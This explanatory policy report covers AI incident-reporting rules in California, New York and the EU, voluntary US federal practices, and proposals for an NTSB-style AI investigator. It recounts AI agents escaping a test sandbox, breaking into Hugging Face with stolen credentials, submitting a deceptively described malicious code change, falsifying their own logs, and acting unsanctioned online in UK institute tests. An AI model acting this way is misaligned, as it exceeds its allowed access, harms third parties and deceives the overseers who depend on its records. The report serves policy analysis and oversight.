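No AI reporting law clearly required Anthropic and OpenAI to consult the US government about the weaknesses they had found in widely used encryption. Laws now require developers to report some other events to an authority within days. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this formal notification from information sharing, which is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

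Four sets of rules matter most to the developers of advanced models:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", of which the law defines four kinds | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
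| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same four kinds | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority where it happened | Written to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers backed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
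| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary to sign; the legal duty behind it dates from August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it from August 2026 |

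The EU classes an AI system as high-risk if it is used in a listed field, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety component of a regulated product. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, which signatories use to show that they meet the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

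New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. It is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the period begins only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation delays the report. The governor signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, includes the 24-hour rule and gives 2028 as the year of the new office's first annual report.

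The two states require very little information in a report. CounselStack's copy of California's statute lists the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither list includes the model's version, the logs or a way to reproduce the problem, so an official could not judge from the required information alone whether a report was correct. The EU code requires more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. It also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

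Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule suits a hiring tool better than an agent that is still attacking somebody, although stopping an agent may not require changing the model.

### Which rules covered the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these triggers because few people would deny it was serious. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that California did not require OpenAI to report it, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

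Both reasons are slightly off. According to a summary by the California State Assembly, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (the law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident)
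- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The fourth kind requires no injury. Its exclusion is also narrower than KQED suggested. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill.

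Even so, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. The agents certainly subverted its controls, but not obviously through deception. According to KQED, they exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service for fetching software, then moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. The clearest deception that METR's team described, a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, was aimed at Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. Some agents also put false entries in their own records, which is closer to what the law means, though the entries the team found were small. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, and that the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

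The same analysis notes that amendments had limited the first and third kinds to cases of death or bodily injury. If loss of control alone had been enough, the attack would easily have qualified. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but thought more work remained.

New York's law was not yet in force, but it would probably have led to the same result because its definition closely follows California's. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act would not have applied either, because a hacking test inside OpenAI is not a high-risk system as the Act defines it.

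The EU code comes closest to covering the attack. Its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, and the agents used stolen credentials to break into another company's live systems. A signatory must make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

#### The EU's exemption for research

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules apply to such a test. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. On one reading, this exemption covers the test, because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and most of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model.

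The first of three replies is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents acted on real systems. But OpenAI had meant to keep the test isolated, and the Act defines real-world testing as something a provider sets out to do. The second reply relies on the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which apply the systemic-risk duties throughout a model's life, starting with its large training run. Guidelines cannot override the Act, but they show how the Commission is likely to read it.

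The third reply seems the strongest. About 5 per cent of the attackers, or roughly 35 agents, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released that model to the public, so an exemption for testing before release hardly fits it. But it would be odd if the duty to report this attack depended on those 35 agents and not on the several hundred others.

A clear reporting duty might not have brought the news much sooner, because every deadline in the table starts when the developer discovers or becomes aware of something, and OpenAI was slow to recognise that the agents were its own. By the time it did, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no equivalent public disclosure rule for the developer whose model did the hacking.

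### Incidents that developers cannot see or would rather not report

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act, which requires developers to report incidents, works badly when a developer does not know what its model is doing. The paper's main example is from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model cannot observe such an attack. The Act also defines the models it covers partly by the computing power used to train them, which is a poor measure of an agent's autonomy or the tools it can use.

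Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to companies that deploy models, and they want risk criteria to be based on autonomy, tools and setting. They also argue that the Act gives some companies an incentive not to report. To address this, they propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. Easier reporting would help companies that are short of time more than those that fear a lawsuit.

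Both states also accept reports from the public, which could partly fill the gap. Hugging Face could have filed one in California even if OpenAI had no duty to report. But the state's emergency office must review developers' reports, whereas it only "may review" those from anyone else.

### Ten voluntary practices

In October 2026 three US government bodies published a broader framework that nobody has to follow. They were the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly CAISI, which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the government's new term for advanced AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages:

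| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents; 2. Get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour; 4. Test and protect the monitoring tools |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agents |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before running agents again |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

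The framework's central term is "control incident", meaning an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to define a task or keep people in charge. A control incident may happen in development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

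The Hugging Face attack meets this definition, with no need to settle questions about injury, deception or research exemptions. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Anthropic's three break-ins are a harder case because human error had left Claude connected to the internet. However, the agencies say that an incident can count when an agent exploits a weakness caused by human error.

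The word "uninstructed" also excludes cases where an attacker hides instructions in an email and an agent obeys them. The agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, would therefore fall outside the definition, as would using a jailbreak to get help with a weapon. Both could still be AI incidents under the OECD's definition. A network that adopted the US definition would need another category for them.

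#### Preparing for an agent that looks for weaknesses

Several of the preparatory steps address what went wrong over the summer. The agencies advise developers to restrict agents' network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and to limit communication between agents to intended channels. They also advise developers to search for places where agents could leave notes for one another or copy a model's weights. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities, according to the agencies, as OpenAI's agents did with both the software service and the message boards.

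The second practice includes drills, severity scores, a channel for reports from outsiders and partnerships with independent auditors. The agencies don't provide a severity scale, but list the subject under future work. Until they finish one, two developers could give the same escape different scores, making their reports hard to compare.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance also warns against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI. Following that advice would be a large change. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. METR had the same difficulty in its own inquiry at OpenAI. The guidance also recommends that senior executives take part in decisions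 to pause or restart a project, after being told the risks.

#### Evidence, notification and publication

Under the fifth practice, developers should keep evidence as well as collect it. For an agent, the list by Ezell and colleagues is a good guide to what to keep. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which a developer discards after a test. This could conflict with the fifth practice, because discarding the infrastructure can destroy the evidence unless the logs are already stored elsewhere.

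The last three practices cover reporting to the people affected, the government and the public. Reporting to the public goes beyond California's law, which exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Publishing reports helps people count incidents as well as learn from them. In July, KQED could name only two developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnson reported that by October Google and Meta had disclosed escapes too, and that many researchers at the companies thought hundreds or even thousands might have occurred over the summer. Nobody can check that estimate, and neither state law requires developers to report near misses.

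#### The complaint about victims

In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) complained that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response, so he has a commercial interest in what victims do next.

The guidance advises developers to open a channel for affected third parties and to coordinate with them. But it is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and its advice reaches victims only through the developer. That is little help while the source of an attack is unknown, as it was at first for Hugging Face. A guide for organisations in that position would cover how to recognise an AI agent in the logs, which developers to call and what to ask them to preserve.

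#### Why the practices are voluntary

The agencies say the practices are meant to guide "emerging approaches" in a fast-evolving area, and they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. The NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. There is a good case for encouraging adoption rather than requiring it, because the agencies could publish the practices within three months of the summer's incidents, and a binding rule with the wrong technical details might be hard to correct.

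Binding rules can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. The rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). But a company with something embarrassing to report can ignore voluntary advice.

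State law can make federal advice binding. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the federal alternative and then fails to meet its standards violates California law. New York's office will also be able to approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The October practices would qualify only if their advice on notifying government matched the states' requirements.

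### What happens after a report arrives

California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, must review a developer's report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting section of the law neither requires the office to employ AI specialists nor provides for a roster of outside ones. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the office needs access to AI expertise and lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

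The section also doesn't list other developers or victims among those who may receive a report. If three companies reported escapes with the same cause, the office might notice the connection but would have no obvious way under this section to warn a fourth. The office must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year, which is useful for spotting trends but far too slow for an emergency. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

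New York put its new office inside a department that supervises banks and insurers, and gave it the power to make rules, which it could use to ask for better reports than the statute's four items provide. The state's attorney general can enforce the Act, but victims cannot sue under it, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains.

#### Federal capacity and the AI-ISAC

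CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, has the most relevant technical staff in the federal government, and it examined Anthropic's safeguards during the Fable 5 dispute. But other agencies don't automatically benefit from its expertise. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, while CISA, which helps to defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later. IFP, a Washington think tank, uses this episode to argue for building up CAISI.

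In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told federal agencies to build AI into existing incident response doctrine. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote this instruction in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for NIST's workshop in May, which more than 400 people attended. NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents.

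The same Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Organisations in banking, health care and other sectors already use similar centres to warn one another about attacks. The AI-ISAC, which is still only planned, would circulate information about AI security threats to operators of critical infrastructure, but someone else would have to check whether reports were true. Its warnings might have helped other organisations more than Hugging Face itself.

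Companies have meanwhile turned to METR and Redwood Research. Johnson reports that critics ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms, which have more people and long experience with break-ins. Those firms would be well suited to tracing how an agent escaped, but fewer of them have experience in working out what led it to escape, so a government roster would need both kinds of expert.

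#### Britain's institute and the EU's panel

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and can run its own tests. In August it disclosed an incident in its own evaluations, and its investigation showed what such staff can do. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes its finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs, or about 8 per cent. The institute catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* emphasised how much deception was involved.

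The institute could be this precise because it had run the tests and held the records. It has no legal power to demand similar records from a developer, and Britain has no general law requiring developers to send it incident reports. The institute was also investigating itself, so people have to trust its account much as they have to trust Anthropic's.

The European Commission has the strongest combination of powers and expertise. In 2025 it said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, though many of them work on policy and funding. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf.

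Some of those experts can come from a scientific panel created by the AI Act. The Commission allowed for up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of every AI developer and publish declarations of interest. These requirements are stricter than any that METR or the Cryptography Incident Review Group had in 2026. National authorities can also ask members for help, and may have to pay for it.

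The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", without waiting for a company's report, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. An alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for writing one or require the panel to keep anyone on call.

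## Proposals for a permanent AI incident body

No government yet has a permanent team to go to an AI developer after an incident, secure the records and tell the public what happened. Some people want an investigator with legal powers, like the one that examines plane crashes in the United States. Others want developers, before they release a model, to agree with the government on what would count as an incident. Another proposal calls for published rules on when a country should call in other countries.

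### A federal investigator

In September 2026, soon after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in The Guardian that Congress should create a federal investigative body. It would be able to compel documents and testimony, examine the models involved and work with outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

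These proposals are modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency with about 400 employees. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decide whether to order them.

An Alaska Airlines accident shows the sequence. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. In a preliminary report about a month later, the NTSB said that four bolts had been missing from the panel but did not name a cause. It did not determine a probable cause until June 2025, when it blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. It is therefore fairer to compare METR's first inquiry at OpenAI with a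 preliminary report than with a final one.

To keep the board's conclusions apart from legal blame, the law bars anyone from using its report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This gives companies less reason to dispute the report's wording. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports.

#### The party system

The NTSB is too small to employ a specialist in every aircraft, so it invites organisations connected with the accident to join the investigation as "parties". These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. Each party supplies technical staff, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party, and parties may not release information about the investigation without permission. Parties can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board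 votes on the cause.

The arrangement at OpenAI was roughly the reverse of a party system. METR's team asked the company for data, and the company could redact the report. Under a party system, OpenAI would have supplied engineers and the government would have controlled the report's text. Hugging Face could also have taken part.

Critics have complained about the system for decades. In a 2000 study for the NTSB, the research organisation RAND concluded that the system creates inherent conflicts of interest, since manufacturers and airlines often expect lawsuits over the accident being investigated. RAND urged the board to draw more on outside experts, such as those at NASA and universities. Victims' families also object that the manufacturer can take part in the investigation while they cannot.

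Defenders reply that nobody else knows the machine as well as its manufacturer, which can start fixing a fault as soon as its engineers see it. The parties also check one another, because a pilots' union has good reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilot. The board also enforces its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system after Tesla released information early, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information about the panel inquiry after an executive discussed the case with reporters.

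The mutual checking would probably work less well for AI. One company often has nearly all the relevant knowledge, and AI has no equivalent of the pilots' union. Rival developers could challenge the company's account, but they would see its secrets in the process.

A subpoena also cannot recover evidence that no longer exists. Boeing could not find records of the work on the panel, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage, which the company kept for 30 days. AI developers also delete some logs after a set period, so a body investigating AI incidents would need a rule requiring developers to keep certain records, as aircraft operators must.

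### Agreeing in advance what counts

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system that starts before anything has gone wrong. Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The proposal has four main steps:

1. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Evidence has to support each claim.
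2. Any event that weakens one of those claims counts as an incident.
3. The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
4. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model, and can require all relevant developers to improve their security.

One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. If a user shows that it can, the developer has an incident to report, even if nobody has attacked anything. The definition therefore covers near misses and varies by model.

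Ortega's definition would have made the Fable 5 jailbreak easy to classify, because Amazon's finding weakened Anthropic's main claim about its safeguards. Anthropic would have had to tell a designated agency within a day. The argument about severity would have remained, because the definition sets no minimum for how much an event must weaken a claim. It also leaves the developer to write the claims, and precise claims could require a report every week because they are easier to weaken than vague ones.

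The proposal covers only publicly released models, although Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use. Extending it to internal use looks essential after the summer of 2026, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model.

Ortega borrows from the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, arguing that the worst disasters in those fields and in AI could all kill thousands of people within months. That is a good argument for giving an incident body strong powers but a weaker one for adopting particular procedures, because someone can copy or alter a model in minutes, while aircraft wreckage stays where it fell.

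### When to call other countries

The flowchart by Gomez and colleagues addresses a narrower problem, which is when an incident needs an international response. It puts these questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does it fall in an excluded area, such as military use?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or loss of control by the developer? If so, escalate at once.
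4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The immediate triggers are modelled on the diseases that states must always report to WHO. Of the ten test cases, the flowchart escalated five, produced an alert for two and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, so a connection with a chemical or biological weapon does not guarantee escalation.

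Gomez and colleagues found that neither their own flowchart nor existing laws suit harm with no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that counted as a cross-border incident, there would be a permanent alert. They suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. This seems right, but it suits a regulator with good statistics better than an on-call team.

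### A stolen model

Suppose a developer's security staff discover at night that an intruder has copied an unreleased model's weights to a rented server abroad, but nobody has been hurt.

The flowchart reaches "escalate" at its third question. All the reasons Gomez and colleagues give for acting before harm occurs apply here. The thief may make more copies within hours, the theft could lead to severe and irreversible harm, and the developer cannot see what the thief does with the model. California's law, by contrast, would not require a report of the theft until it led to death or injury.

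Read literally, the first question might stop the process for weight theft, because someone using ordinary hacking tools can steal an AI system without AI causing anything. The designers clearly want weight theft to pass, so the question should explicitly include it. Responders may also be unable to tell whether a theft took place, for example if the logs show a huge encrypted transfer with unknown contents. Waiting for proof could take up critical hours, so a provisional escalation that experts could withdraw the next day would be safer.

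The proposals would handle the confirmed theft differently:

| | Federal investigator | National security case | International criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the theft qualify? | Only if Congress makes it a trigger | Not for an unreleased model; for a released one, if the case relied on secure weights | Yes, at once |
| First step | Order the developer to preserve records | Notify the agency within 24 hours | Ask other countries for help |
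| Powers | Compel evidence and publish findings | Coordinate containment and order improvements | None of their own |

A close copy of the NTSB would probably hand this case to the FBI. The NTSB's investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that an intentional crime may have caused the accident.

### What experts conclude and what officials decide

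In the first days after the theft, technical specialists and government officials have different work to do:

| Experts conclude | Officials decide |
|---|---|
| Whether the thief has a complete, working copy | Whether to tell foreign governments, and which |
| What the model could do without its safeguards | Whether to warn hospitals or power companies |
| Whether other developers have the same weakness | Whether to order them to disconnect systems |
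| How sure they are and what evidence is missing | How much risk to accept in the meantime |

Experts have no special authority to weigh the harm of disconnecting a hospital's software against a small chance of an attack. Such choices also involve legal powers, civil liberties and relations with other countries, and the people who make them should be accountable to the public. But officials should not change a technical finding to suit a decision they have already made.

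The developer will have the evidence first, and it will have commercial reasons to settle quickly on a reassuring explanation. It should therefore secure the logs and record the model versions before anyone debates the causes. Its first report should separate what staff observed from what they inferred, rank the possible explanations, state how confident staff are in each, and record any disagreement. An independent evaluator then needs access to the same evidence and direct contact with an official who can order safeguards before the analysis is complete.

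Officials often have to act on incomplete findings, as the FAA did when it grounded aircraft a month before the NTSB reported the missing bolts. They owe everyone else a record of who decided, when and on what basis. The Fable 5 directive did not specify the government's concern, so outsiders could not tell whether officials disputed Anthropic's technical account or accepted it and still thought the risk too high.

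By the third day of an incident, employees will be talking about it and customers will have noticed any restrictions. The public can reasonably expect to know whether the developer has suspended access, who is investigating and when the next update will come. Evaluators and officials need far more, but only people working on a fix need details that would let somebody repeat the attack. Information should be withheld only to prevent a specific danger, and somebody should check later whether that danger was real. If the evidence points to another country, technical staff in both countries should talk before either government publicly accuses the other, which requires an existing channel between them.

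### Objections to a permanent body

**Capture** could come from industry or from politicians. An AI incident body would hire from the companies it investigates, and some staff would hope to return to them. The more recent examples involve political pressure. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that reviewed major hacks, depended on an executive order. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign against telephone companies. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reported that four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board.

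DHS's earlier proposal, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have written the board into law, with outside experts serving two-year terms in a personal capacity. A statute helps protect a board but doesn't guarantee that its members will keep their posts. The administration removed the NTSB's vice chair in May 2025 even though that board is established by statute, as Local 10 reported in *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair* (2025).

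**Leaks** worry developers because an investigator would hold their most valuable secrets. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting confidential information by law. That would deter careless officials, but a case at the NTSB shows that it wouldn't prevent every accidental disclosure. US law already protected cockpit recordings when the board published spectrograms (images of sound) from its investigation of a UPS cargo plane crash. According to OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), people used AI tools to turn the images back into audio and shared it, and the NTSB suspended public access to its investigation files. An AI incident body would have to test what current models can reconstruct from a document before publishing it.

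Duplicate investigations are already a problem without a new agency. After the Hugging Face attack, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, 15 states told it to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general opened a wider inquiry, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Arnold and Llerena would let one agency investigate first. But the NTSB's priority applies only to other federal agencies, so a similar rule would not hold back the states. A single trusted set of facts might still save investigators some work.

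The objection that a permanent body would have **too few incidents** to keep specialists busy was more convincing a year or two ago. METR's Frontier Risk Report alone documented 44 incidents, and it came out before the summer's break-ins. A permanent body would more likely have to choose which cases to investigate fully, as the NTSB does when it gives most small-aircraft accidents a limited investigation. In quiet periods, staff could run drills and study near misses.

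There is some evidence that specialists would value this work. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 people from industry, government and research ranked the field's needs, placing incident information sharing second in importance and response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand that market. The rankings also support coordination in general more than a new agency, since a playbook costs much less.

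**Chilled disclosure** is the hardest of these problems to dismiss. A company that expects a subpoena may write less down, investigate less thoroughly or stop inviting outsiders such as METR. Disclosure is already risky. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in response to findings OpenAI itself had published, and complained that the company had "redacted many important details".

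Aviation encourages reporting by running a confidential channel alongside its accident investigator. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected reports of mistakes and near misses. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. An AI version could protect companies and employees who report near misses early, and leave compulsory investigation for serious incidents. This protection would not persuade a company to report if it worries more about how its customers will react than about its regulator.

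### Bills before Congress

By December 2026, Congress was considering several related proposals, but most dealt more with reporting or emergency powers than with investigation. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply with such orders.

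The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined on 19 November, would also combine incident reporting with emergency authority to stop a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) limits that authority to cases of "serious and immediate danger" and includes civil penalties for violations. The sponsors had not yet published the bill's text. Neither power would have helped much against the thief in the stolen-model example, who has a separate copy.

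The Fable 5 order showed that emergency powers need a check. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would allow emergency intervention when existing standards can't keep up with a threat. A court would promptly review the intervention, so a judge would at least see the government's reasons.

Two other proposals would expand the Commerce Department's role. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary for AI Security would receive incident reports and license outside auditors, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the department's AI testing centre and move it out of NIST, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The centre would run a system of reporting and independent audits. That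 money could pay for the kind of staff an investigator needs, though the centre's work would be closer to a regulator's.

The proposal that sounds closest to Arnold and Llerena's idea is a bipartisan bill that appeared on 18 November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the bill's sponsors also wanted safeguards for the government's own AI agents. The board's effectiveness would depend largely on whether it could compel evidence, which the old Cyber Safety Review Board could not. A July draft from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but as part of a plan for testing models before release.

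Congress has been slow on even modest measures. A bill on tracking AI incidents and managing vulnerabilities, first introduced in 2024, is now part of a package of more than 20 bills, according to the Office of Congresswoman Ross. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, have formed a caucus that plans to convene developers, independent experts and officials after AI security incidents to brief lawmakers. This would be another improvised group, but the caucus would regularly host it.

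The parties still disagree about whether new law is necessary. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that at a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they wanted new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing the laws it had. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, also reported that members thought current legislation might be enough. Existing law may well be enough to punish a company for a break-in, but it gave no federal agency the job of finding out how the Hugging Face attack happened.

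## Who does the work, who pays and whose interests they carry

The people who examined the Hugging Face attack worked for several employers. METR and Redwood Research supplied three investigators. OpenAI also worked with the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. No law required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did, and Platformer described OpenAI's decision to give METR access as a further voluntary step.

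An expert's employer may influence their work, but so may anyone else who funds it, chooses the case, holds the evidence or controls what the expert publishes.

| | Who employs the experts | Who funds the work | Who chooses the cases | Who controls the evidence | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Carnegie Mellon University | Mainly the US government | CERT/CC | The finder and the vendor | CERT/CC sets the date; vendors have no veto |
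| WHO's outbreak network | Partner institutions | Partners pay salaries; WHO pays for travel | The affected country, by asking for help | The affected country | WHO |
| METR at OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Their donors; OpenAI gave API credits | OpenAI, by agreeing to an inquiry and limiting its scope | OpenAI | OpenAI, for non-public information |
| CIRG | Universities, research institutes and companies | Not published | The group, under no published rule | Whoever made the discovery | No outside veto is known |
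| NTSB | The NTSB; parties lend staff | US Congress | The NTSB, within limits set by law | The NTSB, which can subpoena it | The board decides; parties have no veto |

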